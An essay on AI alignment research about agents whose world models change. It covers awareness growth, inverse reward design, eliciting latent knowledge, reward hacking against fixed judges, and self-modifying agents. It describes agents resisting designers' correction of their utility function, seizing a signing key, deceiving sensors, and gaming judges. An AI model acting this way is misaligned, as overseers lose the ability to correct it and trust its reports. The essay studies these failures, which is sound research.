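The utility u works exactly like a fixed default, but in this theory the number comes from the person's own choices. A captain who refuses to sail west reveals a u of at most 0.5. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson reason in the same way about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Suppose a policymaker thinks spraying would be 10 units better than not spraying in every contingency she can describe, and that these contingencies have a total probability of 0.9. If she still refuses, she must think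 spraying would be at least 90 units worse, on average, in the contingencies she can't describe.

This doesn't help someone designing an agent. The captain and the policymaker already have attitudes to the unknown, and the theorist works out the utility from those attitudes, but a designer has to supply the utility before the agent can make any choices. Steele and Stefánsson say they take an agent's basic values as given and leave the analysis of those values to others.

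#### Objections to the rule about probabilities

Even the rule about ratios is disputed. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then somebody points out that your birthday is coming up and they may be planning a surprise party. An affair now seems less likely relative to friendship than it did before, so you have rationally changed the ratio between two old possibilities.

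Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives a harder pair of cases. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant you know of. Then it occurs to you that the singer might be another tenant. If you give this a probability of 0.2, it seems natural to give the landlord and Bob 0.4 each, which raises the probability that the singer is a tenant from 0.5 to 0.6.

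In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. If you give Stonehenge a probability of 0.2, the lion's probability should fall from 0.5 to 0.3, and heads should stay at 0.5 because a second tails design doesn't make tails more likely.

Both cases start with two equally likely possibilities, one of which turns out to have a second version. In the flat case the new version should take probability from both possibilities, but in the coin case it should take probability from only one. As with de Blanc's two identical rooms, the structure of the problem doesn't settle the answer, and one also has to know something about flats and coins. Mahtani thinks people already have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered, and that how surprised they would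 be to learn of a possibility shows their attitude to it.

Several people have tried to repair or replace the rule. Roussos argues in *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024) that one must work out how the list of possibilities has changed before applying any rule about probabilities. De Canson defends orthodox Bayesianism in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* by treating every case as one where something the person could already entertain is split. In a generalisation by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), a discovery can also rule out old states, which seems right for a machine that has just learned that there are no witches. Pettigrew wrote in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022) that the field still lacked a satisfactory account.

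A designer could accept this disagreement, because evidence will usually correct a poor initial probability. If the agent assigns Stonehenge a probability of 0.2 and then sees a thousand coins, the 0.2 soon stops mattering. But however many coins it sees, the agent can't learn from them how much to value a picture of Stonehenge.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

The designers of a diamond maximiser probably never meant its utility function to cover unfamiliar objects. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) turns this idea into an algorithm. Its agent treats the reward function it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, but only for the kind of situation the designer had in mind.

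In one example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where it can. She doesn't consider that the robot might come across lava. A robot that takes her reward function literally gives lava whatever value its terrain detector happens to produce, and may drive straight into it.

The algorithm assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let w be the weights that Alice really puts on each feature of the terrain, and let w̃ be the weights she writes down. Let φ̃ be the average amount of each feature that a robot following w̃ would encounter in training. Then

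$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\propto \exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi)$$

where β is higher for a more careful designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w. The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero whatever Alice writes, and the weight on lava drops out of the formula. If the agent's beliefs about lava were independent of its beliefs about the other features, they stay exactly as they were before it read her reward function.

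The agent has therefore learned that it doesn't know what lava is worth, but it still needs a rule for acting on that. Suppose it initially considered every value from −10 to 10 equally likely for a square of lava. If it maximises expected reward, it will use the average, 0, and may well drive across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it plan for the worst reward weights in a sample, so it stays away. They acknowledge that the same agent would also stay away from a giant pot of gold.

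The tests used grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the harder tests, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. When the reward function used those numbers directly, the cautious robot still avoided the lava. Both the cautious robot and the literal one did worse when the reward function used the output of a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier labelled some of the lava "target", which made the information that would have revealed the mistake much harder to recover. This is a good reason not to force new things into old classes, even in an agent that acts cautiously after classifying them.

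#### Caution needs a reference point

The arbitrary zero causes trouble for worst-case planning too. Suppose the agent is unsure which of two reward functions is right:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function P | 10 | 2 |
| Reward function Q | 3 | 4 |

The worst case is 3 for action 1 and 2 for action 2, so the agent chooses action 1. Subtracting 2 from both of P's values and 4 from both of Q's doesn't change how either function ranks the actions. But action 1 is now worth 8 under P and −1 under Q, and action 2 is worth 0 under both, so the agent chooses action 2. An agent that averaged the two functions would choose action 1 in both versions.

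Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the agent needs a baseline against which to measure rewards. One option is to give the starting state the same value under every candidate reward function, which tends to make an uncertain agent stay where it is. Another is to use the average experience from training, which makes the agent look for situations like the ones it trained on. The training average did best in their tests, and they suggest this was because the test maps were so similar to the training map. An agent that has just left a restricted environment may not find any situations like those it trained on.

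The robot also did better when it assumed the worst at each step separately instead of once for the whole path. Assuming the worst once for the whole path requires a single set of weights that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain, and a small sample is unlikely to contain one. But an agent that takes the worst case state by state is again maximising an ordinary utility function, with a very low default value for anything unfamiliar.

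### Asking the designers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to using this kind of uncertainty well. Asking is the only one of the five rules that can bring in new information about what the designers want. It was clearly worth the trouble in the diamond example, but it is worth less when a yes is less likely. If the agent assigns probability p to a yes, asking gains it 60p diamonds, which is 0.6 of a diamond when p is 1%. An agent that gives reasonable weight to its designers' time would leave many small questions unasked, and would still need a rule for those situations.

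The agent also has to recognise its designers, and its definition of a designer may have failed along with its definition of a diamond. One could define the designers by a signal, such as a message with a particular digital signature, because the old and new models share sensor signals. The agent would then obey anyone who had the signing key, and it would have an incentive to obtain the key itself. A goal defined over percepts has much the same weakness.

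If the definition refers to people instead, the old model may not determine who counts as a designer. The agent's makers might have sold their company, or a program might imitate one of them very closely. The agent can't settle this by asking the designers, so it needs another rule for at least this case. Waiting is probably the best one, provided it leads to a situation the old model can describe.

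Even if the agent can identify its designers, they may have no preference to report. *Beyond the human training distribution* defines the human training distribution as the real and imagined situations about which people have firm or vague preferences. Its example is an AI chief executive that has learned from good and bad business decisions to raise a company's share price. If the AI avoids obvious failures, such as hacking the stock ticker, but proposes something far stranger, the shareholders can't report what they think of it, because they have never considered anything like it. The agent would be asking them to make a new decision, which is a slower and more serious request than asking what they already want.

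### Extending the goal

In the January 2016 LessWrong post that prompted the comment about anchoring, Armstrong suggested that an ontological crisis and bad behaviour in a new environment might be the same problem. In both cases, an agent has learned to respond to certain regular features of its surroundings and can no longer rely on them, either because it has found out that they were never what it took them for or because it has moved somewhere that doesn't have them. Armstrong saw both as faulty extrapolation from incomplete training data.

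One reader objected that the features are still present in an ontological crisis and the agent only has to compute them differently. That seems right for familiar objects, which the agent can identify from its old records, but a new environment may contain things it has no records of. Whatever leads the interpreter to return "no old description", the agent then has the same choice of rules. Armstrong's claim is therefore more convincing about valuing undescribed situations than about classifying familiar ones.

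Armstrong later called the general problem "model splintering", which happens when the features and concepts of one world model break down in another. "Concept extrapolation" is the skill of carrying a concept over to the new model despite this breakdown. The series of posts *Concept Extrapolation* includes extreme cases, such as defining human beings in terms of quantum fields. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), including Armstrong, argue in *Concept Extrapolation* that AI alignment requires this skill. A post listed in the index *Concept extrapolation key posts* claims that the skill is also almost sufficient for alignment.

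Armstrong told AXRP that the concept of energy survived relativity, slightly changed but with a definite continuity. Physicists could check this continuity because the old and new formulas for the energy of a moving object differ by less than 0.01% at 1% of the speed of light. Agreement at familiar speeds wasn't enough to pick out the new formula, since countless others would have agreed there too. Physicists also required total energy to stay the same in a collision at any speed, so the concept had a purpose that carried over to higher speeds.

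A diamond maximiser needs something similar. Cutting power and resale price may rank ordinary diamonds in much the same way, but they gave plan B values of 50 and 10. To choose between the two measures, the agent has to know what the diamonds were for, which its designers may never have written down.

### How far can labelled cases reach?

Perhaps the agent could get this knowledge from enough labelled examples. Contributors to an online discussion of AI alignment tested this idea with an argument about what they called automated ontology identification. They imagined an AI that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. A separate program, the reporter, reads the AI's internal calculations and answers "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply correct answers for a set of easy cases, and an automatic method uses these to find a reporter.

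The method must meet two requirements. The reporter must never answer yes when the true answer is no, although it may answer no when the true answer is yes. It must also answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set, because otherwise people wouldn't need it.

Together, these requirements guarantee that whenever the reporter answers yes in a new case, the answer is correct, so one can add that case to the easy set and run the method again. If the true answer is yes in 1,000 cases and people can label 100 of them, at most 900 rounds would find the rest, provided that in each round one can find a new predictor whose calculations contain the information the reporter needs. The contributors didn't prove that the process would find every case, but they found no contradiction in it.

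The contributors found the result hard to believe. Some of the 1,000 cases would be so strange that people would have to adjust their concept of a diamond or a vault to answer at all, and how they adjust a concept depends on what they want from it. The reporter would therefore need to know about human values, but the training data contained only factual answers about easy cases. The contributors asked where the information about values could have come from.

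The argument here depends heavily on the safety requirement, which no method that learns from data is likely to meet exactly. If each round has a 1% chance of a wrong label, the chance of getting through 900 rounds without a mistake is about 1 in 8,500. A realistic method might extend a concept safely for a few rounds but not indefinitely.

Some readers thought the puzzle came from the choice of cases. The argument begins with questions that have objective answers and ends with cases where the question itself has become unclear. If the unclear cases were included from the start, one should doubt that any method could meet the requirements, and assuming that one does will unsurprisingly lead to strange conclusions. Another reader proposed letting the reporter answer "ambiguous". If someone grinds the diamond to dust, or takes it apart and rebuilds it molecule by molecule, nobody then has to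 decide whether it is still in the vault. A planner can look for a plan that leads to a clear yes.

One of the argument's defenders replied with the case of a pet dog. A robotic surgeon turns the dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ is healthy, but the dog can no longer digest any food on Earth, and it starves. Moving or rotating a dog does it no harm, so the reporter would have to distinguish mirroring from those other geometric changes. It can't treat all mirror images as ambiguous, since nobody would mind if a diamond were mirrored. The reporter must therefore already have some information about what people want from dogs and diamonds to answer "ambiguous" in the right cases.

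The reply was that the reporter could stop much earlier, well before the strange cases, by accepting only cases that follow from the labelled ones under fairly weak assumptions, such as their direct logical consequences. This is probably the most realistic version, and a planner that used it would choose plan A over plan B, because it scores an ambiguous outcome no higher than a clear no. But the planner can choose well only while at least one of its plans leads to a clear yes. If new technology has made every available future ambiguous, all its plans get the same score.

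## Does a retained old model still guide a more capable planner correctly?

An old model can have a clear description for every outcome and still guide the agent badly, because the planner keeps improving while the old model stays the same. Suppose the interpreter is right about most plans but mistakenly gives one plan in 10,000 the highest possible score. An agent that considers 10 random plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. With the same interpreter, an agent that considers 100,000 is almost certain to find one, and will choose it unless a plan that really is good gets the same score.

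### Outcomes the old terms leave out

A capable planner will also exploit whatever the old model omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a world with several attributes that people care about and an agent whose utility function counts only some of them. They prove that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. For example, if an agent has 100 units of resources to divide between diamonds and clean water, and its utility function counts only diamonds, it will put all 100 into diamonds.

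A complete list of attributes doesn't guarantee safety either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends this framework to agents that care about all the same attributes as people, and gives conditions under which a slightly wrong utility function can still be catastrophic. In one of its examples, the agent most values the state that people value least, so stronger optimisation makes it more likely to end up there.

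Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based objective causes a catastrophe, even though random or simple behaviour would be safe. A robot that moves at random falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world. They measure how many bits of information an objective contains about what its designer wants, and argue that a safe objective would need an impractically large number. A message of k bits can contain at most k bits of this information. An old model and its utility function are such a message, so they contain no more information about the designer's wishes after the agent has learned quantum physics than before. Labels that people add later increase the total.

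A defender of the design can reply that the old model doesn't need a term for a danger in order to count its effects. If a plan uses a new chemical that would make people ill, the new model predicts the illness, and an old model with terms for people and illness gives the plan a low score. A missing term does harm only if the danger it would describe affects nothing the old model values within the period the agent considers. For example, an agent that looks only 20 years ahead would still give a high score to a medical treatment that removes every symptom but harms the patients' grandchildren.

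I think this reply deals with much of the problem, but only if the interpreter passes on what the new model predicts will happen, not just how things will look.

### What the better model knows and what an observer would believe

The vault with the diamond comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which treats this difference as a central problem of AI alignment. People can train the vault's reporter only on cases they find easy to judge.

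Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. The *direct translator* reports what the AI's internal variables imply about the diamond, while the *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video. They give the same answers until a plan makes the video misleading.

Suppose plan X locks the door and has a 90% chance of keeping the diamond safe, and the camera accurately shows whether the diamond is still there. Plan Y lets a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The direct translator and the human simulator both score plan X at 0.9, but the direct translator scores plan Y at 0 and the human simulator scores it at 1. A planner that relies on the human simulator will therefore choose plan Y.

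A two-model agent can go wrong in the same way. An interpreter that runs the old model on predicted observations is a human simulator with the old model in place of the human. It again gives the agent an incentive to deceive its sensors, the same problem that made goals defined over percepts unattractive. An interpreter that maps the new model's states directly to old ones is safer, but correct labels on familiar cases don't guarantee that training will produce one. If the people who supply the labels make mistakes, training will favour the simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

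Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to separate the two reporters other than by their answers. One idea was to penalise complexity, since the human simulator must contain a whole model of a person. But the translator becomes more complicated as the AI's own model grows, while the simulator stays the same size. This is discouraging for an agent that keeps its old model, because the gap between its two models will probably widen as it becomes more capable. Penalising computation looked more promising, since the translator can reuse work the AI has already done, and they left it open as a possibility. They also considered the worst case, in which the AI's model has no variables that resemble diamonds or robbers.

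The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss another idea, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video. Its answers vary a great deal but give no information about the diamond beyond what the video shows.

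Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved a general version of the difficulty. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that does not favor any agent over others that perform equally well in training may then produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of reporting its own beliefs. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and they follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent will simulate the evaluator.

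Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the problem doesn't depend on a difference in ontology. Their main theorem shows only that training may go wrong, not how often it will, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the agent.

According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and researchers have found directions in models' activations that track truth without using labels. The paper proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it the quality each time, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. A designer could train an interpreter this way, but it would have to extrapolate beyond the best evaluator it had encountered, and several extrapolations might fit the training data equally well.

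### Fixed judges and improving policies

With no two-model agent to test, the nearest measurements come from language models that researchers optimise against a fixed judge.

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimised language models to score well with the proxies. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold score first rose with the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original, and eventually fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines for methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

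Aouad and colleagues asked how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data behind the proxy. In their theoretical model, M comparisons between pairs of responses allow an average gain of at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of the true rewards and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. More data raises it very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 37%.

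They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they picked the response it scored highest from up to 8,192 candidates, then recorded the peak average gold score as the number of candidates varied. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for sharply diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

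If a similar limit applies to an agent that keeps its old model, greater capability will stop helping unless people also supply more information about what they want. But the formula gives only an upper limit on results, and doesn't imply that they must get worse once the agent reaches it.

In another experiment, results did get worse. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions. A fixed judge, GPT-4o mini, scored each answer against a written list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to a separate set of test questions.

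On the medical test, both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 percentage points to 44. On the science test, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. A constant bias in either judge can't explain these results, because it would shift all of that judge's scores equally. The stronger judge's errors could still have changed as the answers changed, but the answers had also become more like templates, which suggests that the model had learned shortcuts.

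Yang and colleagues then left out a random part of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut always worked. With about half of the criteria removed, the decline on the science test shrank to 16.4 points. This is a useful improvement for very little extra work, but most of the decline remained.

An imperfect judge doesn't always make results worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every true score. Its scores are wrong, but it still ranks all answers correctly, so nobody can exploit it. Errors do harm when they favour the answers that optimisation finds. In one case the paper reports, a prompt change raised a system's explanation-quality score from 23.1% to 80.0% by getting it to imitate the expected wording, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

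The comparison with a two-model agent is rough. The agent might do better, because a good interpreter could use everything the new model predicts, whereas the judges in these experiments saw only the finished answers. The agent's utility function is also assumed to be exact for old-model states, while a reward model only estimates what people want. But the judges and the models they scored had all learned from human text and shared broadly similar concepts, so an agent that has replaced its physics might do considerably worse. The experiments make it plausible that an evaluator can be reliable early on and mislead a better optimiser later, but we can infer little from their percentages about how soon this would happen to an agent with two models.

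A designer could respond by limiting how hard the agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the right limit on capability avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. That limit is hard to find without a gold judge to show when the true score has peaked.

### A fixed utility function with a changing interpreter

An agent can keep its utility function as the programmer wrote it and still change its goal, because the interpreter determines what the function applies to. For example, the temperature goal has two states in the old model, warm (worth 1) and cold (worth 0). One interpreter labels a region warm if the gas molecules in it move fast on average. Another labels it warm if it would quickly heat an object placed inside. The two interpreters always give the same label at ordinary air pressure, and all the agent's records come from regions at that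 pressure.

The agent now considers two plans. Plan X pumps out nearly all the air and heats the little that remains, while the walls stay cold. The remaining molecules move very fast, but there are too few of them to warm anything. Plan Y runs an ordinary heater that has an 80% chance of working.

| | Judged by molecular motion | Judged by heating power |
|---|---|---|
| Past records, heated region | 1 | 1 |
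| Past records, unheated region | 0 | 0 |
| Plan X | 1 | 0 |
| Plan Y | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The agent chooses X with one interpreter and Y with the other. If a routine update replaced one interpreter with the other, the agent's choice would change, and someone checking the utility function and all the old records would find nothing wrong.

Friedl and colleagues prove a lemma that covers this kind of case. If two goals lead to the same best behaviour throughout training but differ greatly elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between capable agents may produce one with the wrong goal. Real training methods are rarely indifferent and often favour simpler solutions. This bias would determine which interpreter the agent gets, but the simpler interpreter may not be the one the programmer meant.

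#### Freezing the interpreter

Freezing the interpreter once it works well prevents drift and lets people test a single version thoroughly. It would also stop the agent from setting every state to "warm".

But a frozen interpreter can't learn from corrections. If it judges by molecular motion, the agent will still prefer plan X after its programmers have explained the mistake. A better planner also has unlimited time to search for the interpreter's errors, as the language models did with their fixed judges.

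A frozen interpreter also works only with the new model it was built for. When the agent learns a better model, the interpreter has no valid inputs, and the agent has another ontological crisis. The designer could freeze the new model too, but then the agent could no longer improve its predictions, which was the reason for having two models. Another option is to translate each later model into the frozen one, but this loses any distinction that the frozen model can't express.

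#### Treating the interpreter as a hypothesis

A better reply is to keep both interpreters as hypotheses about what the programmer meant. If the agent gives each a probability of 0.5, plan X has an expected value of 0.5 and plan Y has an expected value of 0.8, so it chooses Y. Asking the programmer first would raise the expected value to 0.9, so the agent has a reason to welcome the correction.

The designer then has to fix in advance the list of possible interpreters, their starting probabilities and the rule for learning from answers. If the right interpreter isn't on the list, no answer can lead the agent to it. This still seems preferable to freezing a single interpreter, because the agent can correct the mistakes the designer allowed for. Until it gets an answer, the agent can also favour plans on which the interpreters agree, which is similar to using the cautious scoring rules for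 unclassified situations.

### Would the agent keep its old model?

A sufficiently capable agent might be able to edit its own program and delete the old model. The standard argument is that it wouldn't want to, because it would be less likely to achieve its present goal if its future self pursued a different one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalize this argument as a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and show that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

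One of their examples is a chess program that discovers a bug. By typing a certain command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose each step into the future counts for 10% less than the step before, so that a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 10. Playing well earns an average of 0.6 per step, or 6 in total. After the change, the program would play carelessly and earn 0.1 per step by its original standard, or 1 in total.

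| Kind of agent | How it judges the change | Value of changing | Value of not changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have afterwards | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, but without predicting that it will play differently | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present function, with a correct prediction of how it will play | 1 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, the ignorant agent might make it by accident, and the realistic agent doesn't make it. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original utility function.

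A realistic two-model agent would therefore refuse to replace the goal "keep the region warm" with "get a high thermometer reading". It would predict that its future self would just heat the thermometer, leaving the region cold by its present evaluation. It might still delete the old model if it had first stored the value of every new-model state, since the deletion wouldn't then change any of its choices.

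The theorem makes demanding assumptions. The agent must know how each modification would affect its later behaviour, and neither its beliefs nor its utility function may depend on the modifications themselves. The utility function must also be defined for every possible history of actions and percepts, which rules out the ontological crisis by assumption. The theorem's protection therefore applies to whatever evaluation the agent has after interpretation, whether or not that interpretation is right.

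This protection can be a disadvantage. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a badly written utility function. The agent will also want to stop learning about values if that learning changes its utility function. For example, an agent that judges warmth only by molecular motion values plan X at 1 and plan Y at 0.8. If it expects new labels to make its future self choose Y, it has a reason to avoid them. An agent that treats its interpreters as hypotheses doesn't have this incentive, because it already counts the labels as evidence about its present goal.

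### Recasting values in simpler terms

In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a less deliberate way for an agent to lose its old goals, in which it learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. The main human example is utilitarianism. Someone who begins with many moral intuitions may come to care mostly about total welfare and treat everything else as a means to it. A person who once valued honesty for its own sake may then lie whenever it seems useful.

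Ngo thinks that how far this goes depends on two pressures: simplicity, which favours fewer and broader values, and conservatism, which favours keeping the existing ones. Training tends to favour simple solutions in neural networks, but it changes a network only gradually. The result can be good or bad. An AI that values obedience and human morality might come to value what people would want under ideal conditions, whereas one that values curiosity and access to tools might come to value power.

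Ngo argues that a value is simple if the agent can express it in the concepts it already uses to predict the world. A goal expressed in the old model's concepts is not simple in this sense, because the agent, by design, no longer predicts with them. A training process that favours simplicity would therefore tend to remove the old model, or to replace its goal with a similar one expressed in the new concepts. Ngo also expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than people, partly because they have less need to save space, and accepts that the whole account is speculative.

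#### The exchange about value translation

A commenter on the post asked why an agent would make such a change. If it values X, Y and Z and discovers a simpler value W that would generate all three, it still values X, Y and Z. It may use W as a shortcut, but it should keep checking W against the original values.

The commenter called this value translation. Suppose an agent cares only about whether Alice is well off, and believes she has a 0.9 probability of being well off in a growing economy and 0.5 in a shrinking one. When it plans on a national scale, it can save effort by assigning those numbers to the two economies as their values. But if a plan makes the economy grow by bankrupting Alice, the shortcut rates the plan 0.9, while the agent's original value rates it 0. On this view, people drift towards abstract values because they forget which values were shortcuts, and an ideal agent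 wouldn't forget.

Ngo replied that the original values don't always survive when someone discovers a better abstraction, because they may turn out to have been unclear from the start. For example, someone with two moral rules may have no way to decide cases where the rules conflict. They can keep both rules and accept that many questions have no answer, or adopt a simpler principle that answers those questions but changes the rules.

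The commenter offered a simpler case, an agent that wants a particular gear to turn once a minute, and argued that learning what the rest of the machine does gives the agent no reason to want anything else. Ngo answered that the gear will wear down, and the agent will have to decide what counts as the same gear. Ngo added that the agent may also realise it cared about whichever gear drives the piston. The commenter regarded these as ontological crises or discoveries about what the agent already valued, and thought Ngo was treating separate processes as one.

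The two positions partly overlap. Ngo agreed that translated values could remain only shortcuts, and the commenter agreed that an agent with a strong enough preference for simplicity would change its values. The commenter is more convincing about situations that the old model describes well, because an agent that works as Everitt and colleagues assume has no reason to give up its old goal there and can check its shortcuts against the old model. Ngo is more convincing about situations that the old model doesn't describe, because it provides no answer for the agent to preserve.

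Which account fits an actual system also depends on how people build it. The theorem applies to an agent that decides on its own modifications, but training can change a network's values without the network deciding anything. A designer who wants to keep an old model should therefore store it where further training can't alter it. The interpreter would still have to learn, so training could change the goal by changing the interpreter.
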